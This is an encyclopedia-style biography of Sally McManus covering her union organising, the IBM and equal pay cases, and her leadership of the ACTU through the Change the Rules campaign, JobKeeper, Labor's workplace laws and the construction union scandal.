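# Sally McManus: from union organiser to Secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions

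## Education, organising and the Australian Services Union, to 2017

Sally McManus is an Australian trade unionist who was Secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national body to which most Australian unions belong, from 15 March 2017 to 28 August 2026. She was the tenth Secretary and the first woman to hold the post. Before joining the ACTU's leadership, she worked for two decades at the Australian Services Union (ASU), which covers community, clerical, call-centre, IT, local government and other service workers. She rose from trainee to head of its branch for New South Wales (NSW) and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT).

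The Canberra Times article *Simplistic abuse of Sally McManus highlights our political immaturity* described the ACTU's Secretary as effectively its chief executive. It reported that 15 per cent of the Australian workforce belonged to the ACTU's member unions when McManus took over.

The ACTU is a federation of unions, known as affiliates. The affiliates recruit workers, negotiate pay with employers, represent members in disputes and organise strikes. The ACTU coordinates them, lobbies governments over workplace law, runs national campaigns and argues the unions' case when the national tribunal reviews minimum wages each year. Its Secretary has a large public platform but rather little direct power, because each affiliate answers to its own members and elects its own leaders.

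Affiliates also choose the Secretary. The ACTU's constitution (ACTU, 2024) gives the central role to Congress, a meeting of affiliates' delegates, normally held every three years, that elects the officers and decides policy. Between congresses, a smaller Executive of officers and union representatives runs the organisation and fills vacant offices. Votes on the Executive can be weighted, so a show of hands does not always settle a question. McManus first became Secretary by filling such a vacancy, when Dave Oliver left partway through a term.

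### Macquarie University and the first trainee organisers

McManus grew up in western Sydney, went to Carlingford High School and studied philosophy at Macquarie University. According to Australian Unions' *Sally McManus, ACTU Secretary*, the union movement's own short biography, she was the first in her family to finish high school. At 19 she was elected president of the Macquarie University Union, which was not a trade union but a provider of campus services for students. As president she banned smoking in the university bar and single-use plastics on campus. From the age of 14 years and nine months she worked in a cake shop, delivered pizza, cleaned a school and did school maintenance, and she also worked briefly in a call centre.

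In 1994, aged 22, McManus joined the first intake of Organising Works, a traineeship that the ACTU had just set up in response to falling union membership. Membership fell from about 48 per cent of Australian employees in 1983 to barely 15 per cent in 2015, according to Australian Bureau of Statistics figures cited in a hostile commentary on McManus by the World Socialist Web Site (WSWS). The ACTU borrowed what unionists call the organising model from the United States, where recruitment was harder still. Under the older "servicing" approach, a paid official solves members' problems for them. An organiser instead finds the workers whom colleagues already trust, helps them recruit others, and gets the group to press its own demands, so that the union at that workplace no longer depends on visits from head office.

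That required a different kind of official. The ACTU's *2023 Organising Works Application Pack* (2023) says the programme originally aimed to create a younger and more diverse group of organisers, and that more than 1,000 people have since gone through it. Each trainee works for a sponsoring union and learns on the job. One member of the first intake, in 1994, recalled in ATUI's *Organising Works Report 2023* (2023) that they heard an ACTU official describe the scheme on the radio and applied, although they had no contacts in the union movement and did not belong to a political party. Bill Shorten, who trained alongside McManus in that intake, later left union work and became leader of the federal Labor Party.

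McManus stayed with the ASU, her sponsoring union, and spent about eight years recruiting in call centres and the IT industry. Both industries were growing quickly and had little union tradition. They relied heavily on outsourcing, which moves a job from a large employer with an established union to a contractor without one. McManus later gave this as the main reason for unions' decline, telling the Guardian in 2017 that contracting out and rolling contracts had made workers "much harder to organise". WSWS rejects this explanation and blames union leaders, who in its view negotiated away jobs and conditions until members left in disgust. Outsourcing cannot explain all of a decline that began in the 1980s, but it is a fairly good description of what was happening in the industries where McManus recruited.

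### The IBM agreement

The best-known result of the ASU's work in IT came after McManus had become branch secretary. It followed a fairly hard-fought dispute at IBM. Accounts of her career often credit her with the first collective agreement for IBM workers anywhere in the world, but that claim does not hold up.

The IBM dispute concerned a data centre at Baulkham Hills in north-western Sydney, known as the Flight Deck, which ran day and night for clients such as Westpac, Qantas and Cathay Pacific. Many of its staff had come from other companies with different conditions. An ASU spokesperson said in techpartner.news' *Union members reject IBM's latest offer* that the union wanted a single set of entitlements for all staff, covering pay scales, sick leave and holidays. About half the staff belonged to the ASU, and McManus said it was the union's first collective dispute at IBM.

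iTnews reported in *IBM workers' ballot for better pay* that 46 ASU members at IBM voted in 2008 to apply for a protected ballot, the vote required before a lawful strike in Australia. IBM objected that the ASU had no right to represent these workers. The tribunal ordered the ballot anyway, members turned down IBM's first offer, and the two sides settled that October.

The dispute resumed in early 2010, after the law had changed. The Fair Work Act, the 2009 federal law that sets Australia's main rules on pay, bargaining, dismissal and strikes, lets a union ask the tribunal (then called Fair Work Australia, now the Fair Work Commission) for a "majority support determination". If the tribunal finds that most of the employees concerned want to bargain, the employer must negotiate in good faith, although it need not concede anything or sign a deal. On 23 April 2010 Lea Drake, a senior member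 of the tribunal, made such a determination against IBM. iTnews' *IBM refuses union negotiation* lists pay increases, penalty rates and redundancy packages as the matters for negotiation. IBM appealed, again disputing the ASU's right to represent the staff. The tribunal refused IBM's request to suspend the order during the appeal, and talks began on 12 May.

Redundancy was the urgent issue because IBM intended to move work to India and China. During the talks, the company cut 19 jobs, a quarter of those at the site, and sent some of them to China, according to iTnews' *IBM axes Flight Deck jobs*. In July a majority of staff voted for possible industrial action ranging from overtime bans to indefinite stoppages. McManus said they would strike only if they concluded that IBM was not serious about reaching an agreement.

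The dispute ended in August, when about 80 staff accepted new common law contracts, as Delimiter's *Is IBM's Flight Deck union debacle over?* relayed from the Australian Financial Review. The staff had feared redundancy most, and the contracts provided for defined severance packages, as well as sick leave and annual pay rises, according to the reference article *IBM and unions*.

The union bargained for the group, and each worker then signed a separate common law contract with the employer. They did not get an enterprise agreement, the usual Australian form of collective agreement, which is a single document that employees vote on and the tribunal approves. An enterprise agreement also generally covers people who join later.

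It was also not the first. On 15 December 1998, IBM's German subsidiary IBM Informationssysteme signed a company collective agreement with the white-collar union DAG that let staff choose their own hours between 6 am and 8 pm, as Eurofound recorded in *Agreement individualises working time decisions at IBM* (1999). In Australia, IBM's local services subsidiary had already been willing to make agreements with the Community and Public Sector Union for staff it took over from the telephone company Telstra. Business News' *Strife for IBM subsidiary* describes a strike over its refusal to include newer employees.

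McManus made a narrower claim at the time. In iTnews' *IBM negotiates with union after failed appeal*, she claimed a "world first" in forcing IBM to negotiate collectively. The German agreement does not disprove that, since both sides seem to have been pleased with it. But her claim would be difficult to prove, because IBM has dealt with unions in Italy and Japan for decades.

### Leading the NSW and ACT branch

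Sources disagree about when McManus became branch secretary. Griffith University, introducing her in *End of an era, the future of work*, gives 2004, and WSWS gives 2005. The earlier year is better supported because it fits a career outline in which she became assistant secretary in 2003 and secretary the following year. The sources agree that she left the post in 2015.

Independent Australia's *Sally McManus* lists the branch's members as workers in non-government organisations, public transport, Sydney Water and Hunter Water, airlines and IT. It also notes that McManus was vice-president of Unions NSW, the state's equivalent of the ACTU. Under her the branch grew from 9,500 members to 12,003, a rise of about 26 per cent, while union membership across the country was falling as a share of the workforce. It is hard to say how much of this growth was due to her, because employment in community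 and disability services was also expanding.

One of the branch's campaigns opposed the privatisation of Sydney Water, the state-owned company that supplies the city's water. Australian Unions credits McManus with leading a campaign that prevented the sale, though union opposition was one pressure among others. Sydney Water stayed in public hands, but in 2012 the state government leased out the city's desalination plant for 50 years.

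### The equal pay case

The campaign with the largest effect on wages concerned social and community services, such as women's refuges, disability support, and homelessness and youth services. Most of the employers are charities and other non-profits that depend on government grants, and most of the workers are women. Many were paid at or near the award, the legal minimum rates for their industry, and earned much less than public servants doing similar jobs.

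The Fair Work Act allowed the tribunal to address that gap by ordering equal remuneration for men and women doing "work of equal or comparable value". The word "comparable" meant that a refuge worker could compare her job with different work that demanded similar skill and responsibility. She did not have to find a higher-paid man in the same job, which would have been nearly impossible in a workforce made up mostly of women. Queensland's state tribunal had already awarded community workers large pay rises in 2009 because their work was undervalued. In March 2010 the ASU and several other unions lodged a national claim.

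They argued that state and local government employees did work of comparable value for higher pay. Community workers earned less, they said, because much of their work was caring, which people tend to see as something women do naturally, out of kindness, rather than as a skill. They said governments then based their grants on those low rates, which left employers with no money to pay more.

The pay may have been low simply because the grants were small and the sector's unions were weak. If so, sex had nothing to do with it, and a man in the same job would have been just as badly off. This explanation is hard to separate from the unions' argument that governments could keep grants small because the work was done mostly by women.

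The tribunal gave its first ruling on 16 May 2011. It found that the workers did not have equal remuneration with state and local government employees, and that gender had been important in creating the gap. It also held that the unions did not need to prove discrimination. But it would not attribute the whole gap to gender, and it asked the parties to work out how much of the gap was due to gender.

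This could have defeated the claim, because nobody had a direct way to measure the effect of gender. The unions and the federal Labor government, led by Julia Gillard, responded in November 2011 with a joint proposal to use the proportion of caring work at each job level as a proxy. Gillard also promised more than $2 billion to help cover the cost, which answered the most practical objection to the claim, that charities would have to cut services to pay their staff.

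On 1 February 2012 a majority of the tribunal largely accepted the proposal. It granted rises of 19 to 41 per cent above the award, depending on the job level, and added 4 per cent because bargaining was difficult in the sector. The tribunal phased in the increases over eight years, rather than the six suggested by the unions and the government, in nine instalments from December 2012 to December 2020. Each instalment was about five percentage points for workers at the top level, who received 45 per cent in total, and about two and a half for those at the lowest level covered, who received 23 per cent.

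Union accounts usually give the result as 18 to 40 per cent, close to the main rises without the extra 4 per cent. The campaign took about seven years, and many people share the credit. The ASU brought the case as a national union, alongside other unions, and McManus led the campaign in one of its branches. The outcome also depended on a government willing to pay, because a ruling on comparable value can change what employers owe, but employers in this sector rely on grants to pay it.

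### From Destroy the Joint to the ACTU

McManus also campaigned outside the workplace. In August 2012 the Sydney radio broadcaster Alan Jones said on air that women in public life were "destroying the joint", in remarks that included Gillard, then prime minister. McManus started a Facebook page called Destroy the Joint, and other women, including the journalist Jenna Price, helped build it into a campaign against sexism. When Jones said in late September that Gillard's recently dead father had "died of shame", the campaign's supporters pressed companies to stop advertising on his programme, and in October his station temporarily suspended all advertising on it. As in workplace organising, many people with little individual influence made the same demand of somebody who could not easily ignore them. In 2015 McManus received an Edna Ryan Award for feminist activism in the "Grand Stirrer" category.

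That year she left the branch to become a vice-president of the ACTU and its campaigns director. Her main test was the 2016 federal election, when she ran the unions' campaign over Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Unions and Labor told voters that the conservative Coalition government threatened the scheme. The government called this "Mediscare" and said it had no plan to privatise Medicare. The Canberra Times judged the campaign a success, and the Coalition came close to losing office. WSWS complained from the left that the campaign had encouraged false hopes in Labor, which dropped its opposition to the government's hospital funding cuts during the election. McManus became Secretary about eight and a half months after the vote.

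## Election as Secretary and the Change the Rules campaign, 2017 to 2019

Dave Oliver left the ACTU at the end of January 2017, and on 15 March its Executive elected McManus to replace him. The ACTU's *Sally McManus Elected Secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions* (2017) gives her first aim as reversing a Fair Work Commission decision that cut penalty rates (extra pay for working on Sundays and public holidays) for some of the country's lowest-paid workers. A television interview that evening drew attention away from penalty rates.

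### The unjust-laws interview

Leigh Sales, presenter of the ABC current affairs programme 7.30, asked McManus whether the ACTU would disown the Construction, Forestry, Mining and Energy Union (CFMEU), which had faced 118 court cases. McManus said there was no way it would. The New Daily's *ACTU boss happy for workers to break 'unjust laws'* (2017) quotes her as saying that courts had fined the union for industrial action and that the laws making the action illegal were wrong. She said she believed in the rule of law when the law was fair, "but when it's unjust I don't think there's a problem with breaking it".

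She was talking mainly about safety. She said building workers often stopped work because somebody had died on the site. Crikey reported her complaint that a union could pay more for an illegal strike than an employer paid over a worker's death. Australian workers can generally strike only while negotiating a new agreement. The Fair Work Act makes an exception for people who stop work because they reasonably fear an imminent risk to their own health or safety, but the exception does not cover a protest once the danger has passed.

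Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull said McManus wanted people to obey the law only when it suited them. Two days after the interview, he said that if she thought unions were above the law, "there's not much we can do with her", as SBS News' *Turnbull stands up to ACTU secretary* (2017) reported. Jennifer Westacott, head of the Business Council of Australia, the main lobby group for large companies, asked in its *Statement on the rule of law* (2017) what kind of society would result if everyone ignored the laws they disliked. Bill Shorten, who had been a trainee with McManus in 1994 and was by then Labor leader, also disagreed with her. He said in SBS News' *Shorten, unions boss at odds over the law* that people who disliked a law should change the government and then the law. The Greens, a smaller party to Labor's left, supported her.

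McManus did not retract her comments. In her *Statement from Australian Council of Trade Unions Secretary Sally McManus* (2017), issued the next day, she said earlier generations had won superannuation, Medicare and the weekend through "non-violent so-called illegal industrial action". But she also said unions would change workplace law through advocacy, which in practice was close to Shorten's position.

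She gave a longer reply on 29 March, in her *Speech by ACTU Secretary Sally McManus at the National Press Club* (2017). She said striking was a human right and that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, had found Australia in breach for decades. She quoted Martin Luther King's letter from Birmingham jail on the duty to disobey unjust laws. She also defended union officials who went straight to a dangerous site instead of giving 24 hours' notice, and said the dancing protests in the ASU's equal pay campaign had been illegal too.

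Her critics' best point was that a law binds nobody if each group decides for itself whether it is just. The ILO findings are a partial reply because they provide a standard that unions did not invent, although a finding against a country's strike laws does not permit anyone to break them. The comparison with King is weaker because he wrote on behalf of people whom southern states kept from voting, whereas Australian unionists could vote and had close ties to a party that might soon govern.

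### Enterprise bargaining

McManus then led Change the Rules, a campaign to change the laws. She set out its demands most fully in March 2018, in her second Press Club speech, *Change the rules* (2018). The central complaint was about enterprise bargaining, in which workers negotiate pay and conditions with one employer at a time.

Unions had accepted this system in the early 1990s, under a Labor government. Workers' Liberty's *Are Australian unions going to Change the Rules?* (2018) explains that unions hoped to escape the flat-rate rises of the 1980s, which had held back better-paid members, and to win a share of productivity gains at each company. In its view, they did not foresee how much power they would lose by bargaining in smaller groups.

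One of McManus's examples was the contractor at the bottom of a supermarket's supply chain. Suppose three contractors supply packing labour to the same supermarket. Each pays its workers $25 an hour, charges $26.25, a mark-up of 5 per cent, and has no other costs. Workers at one contractor then win a rise of $2 an hour. Their employer now pays $27 an hour but charges $26.25, so it loses 75 cents an hour unless it raises its price. To keep the same mark-up, it would have to charge $28.35. The other two still charge $26.25, and the supermarket can give them the work when the contract ends.

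Workers who win the rise may therefore lose their jobs, and they know this before they ask for it. They cannot make the supermarket negotiate, because it does not employ them, and they cannot lawfully strike with the other two workforces for a common rise. If all three workforces negotiated one agreement, the supermarket would gain nothing by switching contractors. That would stop the undercutting, but the supermarket could still respond to the rise by buying packing machines or cutting its orders.

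The ACTU wanted workers to be able to bargain across an industry and with whoever really set the price of their labour. It also wanted to stop employers from having an expired agreement cancelled during negotiations, which can return staff to lower award rates. McManus cited Murdoch University in Perth as an example.

Enterprise bargaining was shrinking. *Where To Now for Union Campaign?* (Peetz, Pennington and Stanford, 2019) shows that the number of private-sector agreements fell from 22,638 in December 2013 to 10,333 in June 2018, and the number of employees under them fell by about a third. The labour researcher Alison Pennington blamed restrictive laws. David Peetz, a professor of employment relations, thought the fall was mostly a delayed effect of declining union membership. In his view, employers had kept dealing with weakened unions for a while and then stopped. If he was right,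 new bargaining rules would not reverse the decline unless unions also gained members.

### Strikes

Tom Greenwell described the limits on striking in *Were unions the victims of their own success?* (2018). Workers cannot strike until their current agreement expires, even if they think the employer is breaking it. Their union must then show the Fair Work Commission that it has tried to reach a deal in good faith, and get permission to ballot its members.

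The ballot, usually by post, must list every kind of action the union might take, from an overtime ban to a full-day strike. At least half the members must vote, and most of those voting must agree. The action must begin within 30 days, and the union must give the employer three days' notice, during which the employer can ask the Commission to stop the strike. Workers cannot lawfully strike in sympathy with others, or for a common claim across an industry.

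The Commission must stop even a strike that meets these conditions if it judges that the strike would cause certain kinds of serious economic harm. In January 2018 it stopped a strike by Sydney train drivers, and McManus said afterwards that the right to strike was "very nearly dead". Greenwell pointed out that a strike's effectiveness can count against its legality, which is a serious problem for workers whose bargaining power comes mainly from disruption.

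The ACTU wanted to abolish compulsory ballots and penalties for striking, and to ban lockouts, in which an employer shuts workers out during a dispute. *ACTU Congress*, in the socialist magazine Solidarity, criticised the ACTU's policy for keeping the power to stop strikes that threaten the welfare of part of the population, one of the grounds used against the train drivers.

### Insecure work, labour hire and wage theft

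A casual worker in Australia has no paid holidays or sick leave and usually receives a higher hourly rate instead. McManus said the law did not properly define casual work, so an employer could keep someone on as a casual for years. She cited research that put the average at about three years. The ACTU wanted a clear definition, a right to move to a permanent job, and a limit of two consecutive fixed-term contracts. Employer groups replied that she was hostile to flexible work and exaggerated how common casual jobs were. They disagreed partly because the employers' figure of 20 to 21 per cent was a share of everyone in work, including the self-employed, and casuals make up a larger share of employees alone.

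A labour hire firm employs workers and supplies them to another company, the host, for a fee. The host's enterprise agreement generally covers only its own staff, so a labour hire worker can be paid less for the same job. This also weakens the permanent staff's bargaining position, since the host has a cheaper alternative. The ACTU wanted equal pay for both groups.

"Wage theft" was the campaign's name for underpayment. The Fair Work Commission set minimum rates, but only the courts could order an employer to repay what it owed. Unions had to give notice before entering a workplace and had only limited rights to inspect pay records. The ACTU wanted easier entry and a quick way to recover money through the Commission.

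Some of McManus's figures for underpayment were at the high end of estimates. She said three million workers had lost $5.6 billion in superannuation, the retirement savings that employers must pay. The estimate came from a body representing superannuation funds. A footnote to her speech gives a lower tax office figure of $17 billion over eight years, or about $2.1 billion a year, so the scale of the losses was uncertain.

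The campaign attacked a law that Labor had written. Unions had campaigned against WorkChoices, which John Howard's Coalition government passed in 2005, and helped to defeat Howard in 2007. Labor then replaced WorkChoices with the Fair Work Act but kept tight limits on strikes. Greenwell found that Labor had set out those limits before the election, and that the ACTU said little against them while parliament debated the bill. One union branch, the Victorian electricians, complained to the ILO, which asked Australia to review six sections of the Act. In 2018 Jenny Lambert of the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry said, fairly, that unions were campaigning against laws they had "campaigned for and secured". This history made it awkward to present a new Labor government as the remedy, even if the laws were flawed.

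### Rallies, marginal seats and the 2018 Congress

McManus tied the Change the Rules campaign closely to Labor. In a Melbourne by-election in March 2018, she campaigned for the Labor candidate, outgoing ACTU president Ged Kearney, against the Greens, although the Greens' policies on strikes were closer to the ACTU's. She argued that only Labor members and MPs could change Labor policy.

Unions held mass rallies, the largest in Melbourne, where Solidarity estimated the crowd in May 2018 at 120,000. That October, hundreds of thousands marched across the country, according to The Conversation's *Why are unions so unhappy*. Volunteers knocked on doors, telephoned voters and staffed polling places, mainly in 16 marginal seats. The ACTU also bought more television and radio advertising than ever before, and spent almost $25 million over two years.

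About 1,000 delegates attended the ACTU Congress in Brisbane in July 2018 and elected Michele O'Neil, from the textile workers' union, as president. The Queensland Teachers' Journal's *ACTU Congress comes to Brisbane* (2018) records that McManus and two assistant secretaries "were re-elected to their positions", though this was the first time that Congress, rather than the Executive, had elected McManus as Secretary.

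Congress adopted 26 policies, including a "living wage" in place of a bare minimum. According to Solidarity, there was little debate because union leaders had settled the policies in the months before.

In February 2019 Melbourne University Publishing published McManus's short book *On Fairness*, which made the campaign's case to general readers. It argues, much as her speeches did, that Australia became a fairly equal country because unions, sometimes by breaking the law, won rules that shared out its wealth, and that inequality grew as those rules stopped working. McManus said in 2018 that companies raise pay only to attract scarce skills, because the law requires it, or because their workers have enough collective power to insist. On this view, growth alone would not raise most workers' wages.

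That is a reasonable account of why pay can lag behind profits. Her claim that inequality had reached a 70-year high is less well supported. It relied on one measure, the share of income going to the top 1 per cent, which she described in a footnote as the highest since the 1950s.

### The 2019 defeat

On 18 May 2019 the Coalition, now led by Scott Morrison, unexpectedly won the federal election. Labor's primary vote fell by more than the national average in ten of the 14 seats the ACTU had targeted, excluding newly created seats, according to Solidarity's *Change the Rules never seriously mobilised workers*. McManus called the campaign "magnificent" and blamed Labor's defeat on the mining businessman Clive Palmer's advertising and the Coalition's message on tax.

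Anthony Forsyth, a workplace law professor, gave a more measured explanation in The Conversation's *Where to now for unions and change the rules*. He wrote that the campaign had made the public aware of wage theft and insecure work but offered "very little detail about the type of change it wanted". The Congress policies and McManus's speeches did contain that detail, so Forsyth's criticism applies better to what most voters heard, which was that the rules were broken.

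Left-wing critics objected to the strategy of waiting for a Labor government. Solidarity said unions should have fought the penalty-rate cuts with strikes. Green Left's *Industrial campaign needed to really change workplace rules* (2019) said some activists had quit when the ACTU decided to hand out voting cards that put Labor first, rather than just asking voters to put the Coalition last. It also said the campaign had held no mass meetings where members could debate its demands.

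Some of these critics understated what Labor had offered. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth listed Labor commitments to restore penalty rates, define casual work and limit the cancellation of agreements, and Shorten had promised equal pay for labour hire workers. But Labor had not accepted the ACTU's demands on strikes and was only considering industry bargaining, so a Labor victory would have left the most contested part of the ACTU's programme unresolved.

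The critics' alternative, that Australian unions could recover through organising alone, was also doubtful. The Australia Institute's *Organising and Labour Market Rules* (2022) found no country where more than 20 per cent of workers belonged to unions without strong legal protection for labour rights. This does not prove that legal change must come first, because strong unions may produce strong laws.

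Labor's own inquiry, Emerson and Weatherill's *Review of Labor's 2019 Federal Election Campaign* (2019), attributed the defeat to weak strategy, poor adaptability and an unpopular leader, so the union campaign cannot be blamed for all of it.

The ACTU also commissioned a review but kept it confidential. Its Executive accepted the findings unanimously and made only small changes to the campaign, as William Olson reported in *ACTU decides to stay the course with 'Change The Rules' campaign*. Laws that met some of the campaign's demands came only after Labor won in 2022. In June 2019, McManus called on John Setka to resign as Victorian secretary of the construction union, which she had refused to disown on her first day.

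## The pandemic, new workplace laws and the construction union, 2019 to 2026

After the 2019 defeat, the ACTU faced a Coalition government that wanted to pass the Ensuring Integrity Bill, which would have made it easier to disqualify union officials and deregister whole unions. McManus (2019), in *Statement from ACTU Secretary Sally McManus on John Setka*, warned that ministers would exploit the Setka affair to pass such laws. The Senate rejected the bill on a tied vote in November 2019, when the right-wing populist party One Nation and the Tasmanian senator Jacqui Lambie voted with Labor.

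Over the following years, the ACTU under McManus turned to seeking new legal rights and relying on the Fair Work Commission, the courts and the Fair Work Ombudsman (the federal workplace inspectorate) to enforce them. Mark Bray, an emeritus professor at the University of Newcastle, argued in The New Daily's *After a decade leading the ACTU* that low membership and tight limits on strikes had made legislation more important to unions than ever. These rights cover all employees, including those who never join a union, so they help more workers than a single agreement does but give them less reason to join. McManus also had to deal with the government of the day, which in 2020 was Morrison's.

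### JobKeeper

The Morrison government announced JobKeeper, a wage subsidy, on 30 March 2020, as pandemic restrictions closed much of the economy. Most employers qualified if their turnover had fallen, or looked likely to fall, by at least 30 per cent. They received $1,500 a fortnight for each eligible employee and had to pass on all of it. Everyone got the same amount, roughly the full-time minimum wage, so a casual who had earned $200 a week could receive $750. From late September the government cut the payment in two steps and paid less to people who worked under 20 hours a week. The scheme ended in March 2021.

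JobKeeper left out about 1.1 million casuals who had worked for their employer for less than 12 months, and most temporary migrants. Public universities and local councils could not claim it either.

McManus's main role was in negotiating temporary changes to the Fair Work Act. The government wanted employers on the subsidy to be able to cut hours or change duties without breaking the law, and the ACTU wanted safeguards against abuse. Finance minister Mathias Cormann said on 7 April that McManus and Christian Porter, the industrial relations minister, had agreed on drafting principles the day before (Minister for Finance, *ABC TV*, 2020). When an interviewer asked whether the government would rather negotiate with the ACTU than with Labor, Cormann replied that the nation had to come together (Minister for Finance, *Sky News*, 2020).

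McManus could not get JobKeeper extended to more casuals. She proposed a "reasonableness test" to cover casuals who had counted on having work that year, and said more than half of university workers were casuals (The New Daily, 2020). Porter said on the Sunday that he was listening, but on the Monday he kept the 12-month rule, saying "There has to be a line drawn" (*Porter dashes hopes of extending JobKeeper subsidy to more casuals*, The New Daily, 2020). Parliament passed the scheme two days later.

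In The Treasury's *Independent Evaluation of the JobKeeper Payment* (2023), Nigel Ray estimated that the scheme cost $88.8 billion and preserved roughly 300,000 to 800,000 jobs. He found that excluding short-term casuals and temporary migrants had made it less effective, which supports McManus's case. But the flat rate paid about 11 per cent of recipients more than they had earned before the pandemic, and covering more casuals at that rate would probably have added to the excess.

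The ACTU (2026) later listed "securing JobKeeper payments" among its achievements. Unions and Labor had called for a wage subsidy before the government agreed to one, but there is stronger evidence that McManus herself influenced the safeguards than that she influenced the decision to introduce the subsidy.

WSWS, the publication of the Trotskyist Socialist Equality Party, presents the talks as collaboration. Grenfell (2024), in *Australian union boss Sally McManus defends government attack on construction workers*, recalls that Porter called McManus his "BFF" and accuses the ACTU of helping to impose wage freezes and suspend overtime pay. Unions accepted temporary changes to several awards, but the Fair Work Commission raised minimum wages by 1.75 per cent in 2020, with a later start for the hardest-hit industries.

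### The 2020 industrial relations bill

In May 2020 Morrison set aside the Ensuring Integrity Bill and invited unions and employers into working groups on workplace law. The ACTU and the Business Council, whose head had criticised McManus in 2017, proposed faster approval for enterprise agreements that a union had negotiated. Other employer groups objected that this would favour unions, and the working groups ended without a common plan.

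Porter introduced his own bill in December. An enterprise agreement must normally leave workers better off overall than the award, but for the next two years the bill would have let the Commission approve some agreements that failed this test. The ACTU saw this as a way to cut pay. The bill would also have allowed agreements of up to eight years on large construction projects. Unions wanted one of its measures, a criminal offence of wage theft.

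The government abandoned the change to the test in February 2021. In March, short of Senate votes, it dropped everything else except the provisions on casual work, which became law. These defined a casual by the terms of the original job offer, so years of regular shifts did not make somebody permanent. Many casuals did, however, gain a way to become permanent after 12 months. The ACTU therefore slightly overstates its success in claiming to have defeated "all attempts to reduce workers' rights" under the Coalition.

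### Re-election without a contest

Congress re-elected McManus and O'Neil unopposed on 27 July 2021, and again in Adelaide on 5 June 2024. According to the ACTU (2024), over 1,000 delegates at the Adelaide meeting represented more than 38 affiliates and nearly 1.8 million workers.

When nobody stands against the leaders, the affiliates have usually settled the matter beforehand. A challenger would need support from several large unions, whose leaders generally prefer to negotiate a joint ticket rather than fight in public. The ACTU (2021) thanked all unions for their "united support". The two results are fair evidence that no powerful group of affiliates wanted to remove McManus, but they do not show what the 1.8 million members thought, because only delegates could vote. The second vote came less than six weeks before the construction union scandal, which split the affiliates.

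### The laws passed under Labor

Labor, led by Anthony Albanese, won the May 2022 election. It passed the Secure Jobs, Better Pay Act that December and two Closing Loopholes Acts in December 2023 and February 2024. The three Acts met many of the Change the Rules campaign's demands, but few of its demands about strikes.

The 2022 Act made multi-employer bargaining easier, which had been McManus's central demand. One of its routes is for low-paid sectors such as childcare, where the Commission can also direct whoever funds the employers to attend talks. In December 2024 the Commission approved an agreement that raised pay at dozens of childcare employers by 15 per cent over two years. The federal government paid for the rise, as in the equal pay case.

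A second route covers employers with common interests, such as similar businesses in the same area. A union can bring in an unwilling employer with at least 20 staff if most of those staff agree. The three packing contractors in McManus's example could come under one agreement this way, if each were large enough. Their workers could strike for it after a separate ballot at each company and 120 hours' notice, but the supermarket would not have to bargain with them.

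Employers complained, reasonably, that Labor had not taken the plan to the election. Their warning of industry-wide strikes was harder to justify, given the separate ballots and the need for majority support at each unwilling employer. Parliament also excluded most building work.

The 2023 Act dealt with labour hire, under the slogan "Same Job, Same Pay". A union or a worker can ask the Commission to order that labour hire staff receive at least the pay they would get under the host business's enterprise agreement. The Commission cannot make an order if the host has no such agreement or fewer than 15 employees. Business groups said the law would give novices the same pay as experienced workers, though an agreement can reward experience through pay grades. They also worried about the effect on specialist contractors, and Parliament responded by exempting contracts that supply a service rather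 than labour. In *Statement on ACTU leadership*, workplace relations minister Amanda Rishworth said that thousands of labour hire workers were receiving higher pay.

Since January 2025 it has been a crime for an employer to deliberately underpay staff, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Employers had argued that awards are so complicated that mistakes are inevitable, a concern largely met by limiting the offence to deliberate underpayment. Unions can also enter a workplace without notice to investigate suspected underpayment, if the Commission agrees that a warning would hinder them. But workers still have to recover their money through the courts, although the ACTU had wanted a quick process at the Commission.

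Gig workers find jobs through apps such as Uber and are mostly legally contractors, so minimum wages do not apply to them. Under the 2024 Act, the Commission can set minimum standards on matters such as pay and insurance for those with low pay or little bargaining power. These workers can also challenge an unfair removal from an app. Platforms warned that services would become more expensive and work less flexible. The Commission cannot make these workers employees or set overtime rates for them, which limits both the cost to platforms and the benefit to workers. The law built on the ACTU's older argument that companies used contracting to avoid minimum standards.

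The right to disconnect, also in the 2024 Act, owed much to pressure from the Greens and had not been prominent in the Change the Rules campaign. Employees can ignore messages outside working hours unless doing so is unreasonable, which depends on the urgency of the message, their role and any extra pay for being available. Employers called the rule rushed and vague. It is vague, because the Commission, which can settle disputes, has to decide case by case what is unreasonable.

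Labor also met several less prominent demands. It limited most workers to two consecutive fixed-term contracts, made it harder for employers to cancel expired agreements during bargaining, and replaced the 2021 definition of casual work with one based on how the job works in practice.

The limits on strikes changed little, though the 2022 Act added a compulsory conference before a strike. Bray notes that employers can still, in rare cases, put their own draft agreement to a vote. The Commission can set standards for companies further up a chain of contracts only in road transport, so the ACTU's demand to bargain with whoever sets the price of labour remains mostly unmet.

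### The construction union

In June 2019, McManus asked John Setka to resign. He had said he would plead guilty to harassing a woman. In her statement, McManus declined to discuss charges before the court but wrote that perpetrators of domestic violence had no place in union leadership. The ACTU had no formal power to remove Setka, as The New Daily reported in *Setka remains defiant as ACTU publicly calls for him to quit* (2019), and he stayed for another five years.

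He left in July 2024, as the Nine newspapers and the television programme 60 Minutes published allegations that organised crime had infiltrated the union, by then called the Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union. They alleged that members of outlaw motorcycle gangs, or "bikies", had got union jobs in Victoria and that officials had threatened firms and kept them off public projects.

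McManus said nobody had brought her information about organised crime. Johnson (2024) reports in *Calls for organised crime to be ripped out of any Australian union* that McManus had seen Facebook posts of people said to be bikies and had raised them with the union's leaders. She apologised to the alleged victims and supported an independent administrator. The ACTU then suspended the construction division. McManus said in InDaily's *Cleaning up scandal-hit union could take ‘years’* (2024) that Setka "hates my guts" and that the ACTU had already kept his union at a distance for five years.

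In August Parliament passed a special law, and on the 23rd the construction division went into administration for up to five years, as the Fair Work Commission's *Appointment of Independent Administrator, CFMEU (Construction and General Division)* (2024) announced. The administrator, barrister Mark Irving, removed more than 200 elected officers. McManus said this affected 11 people with full-time jobs, while Grenfell put the number of sacked officials and organisers at 270 or more. The two figures are closer than they look if most of the elected posts were not full-time jobs.

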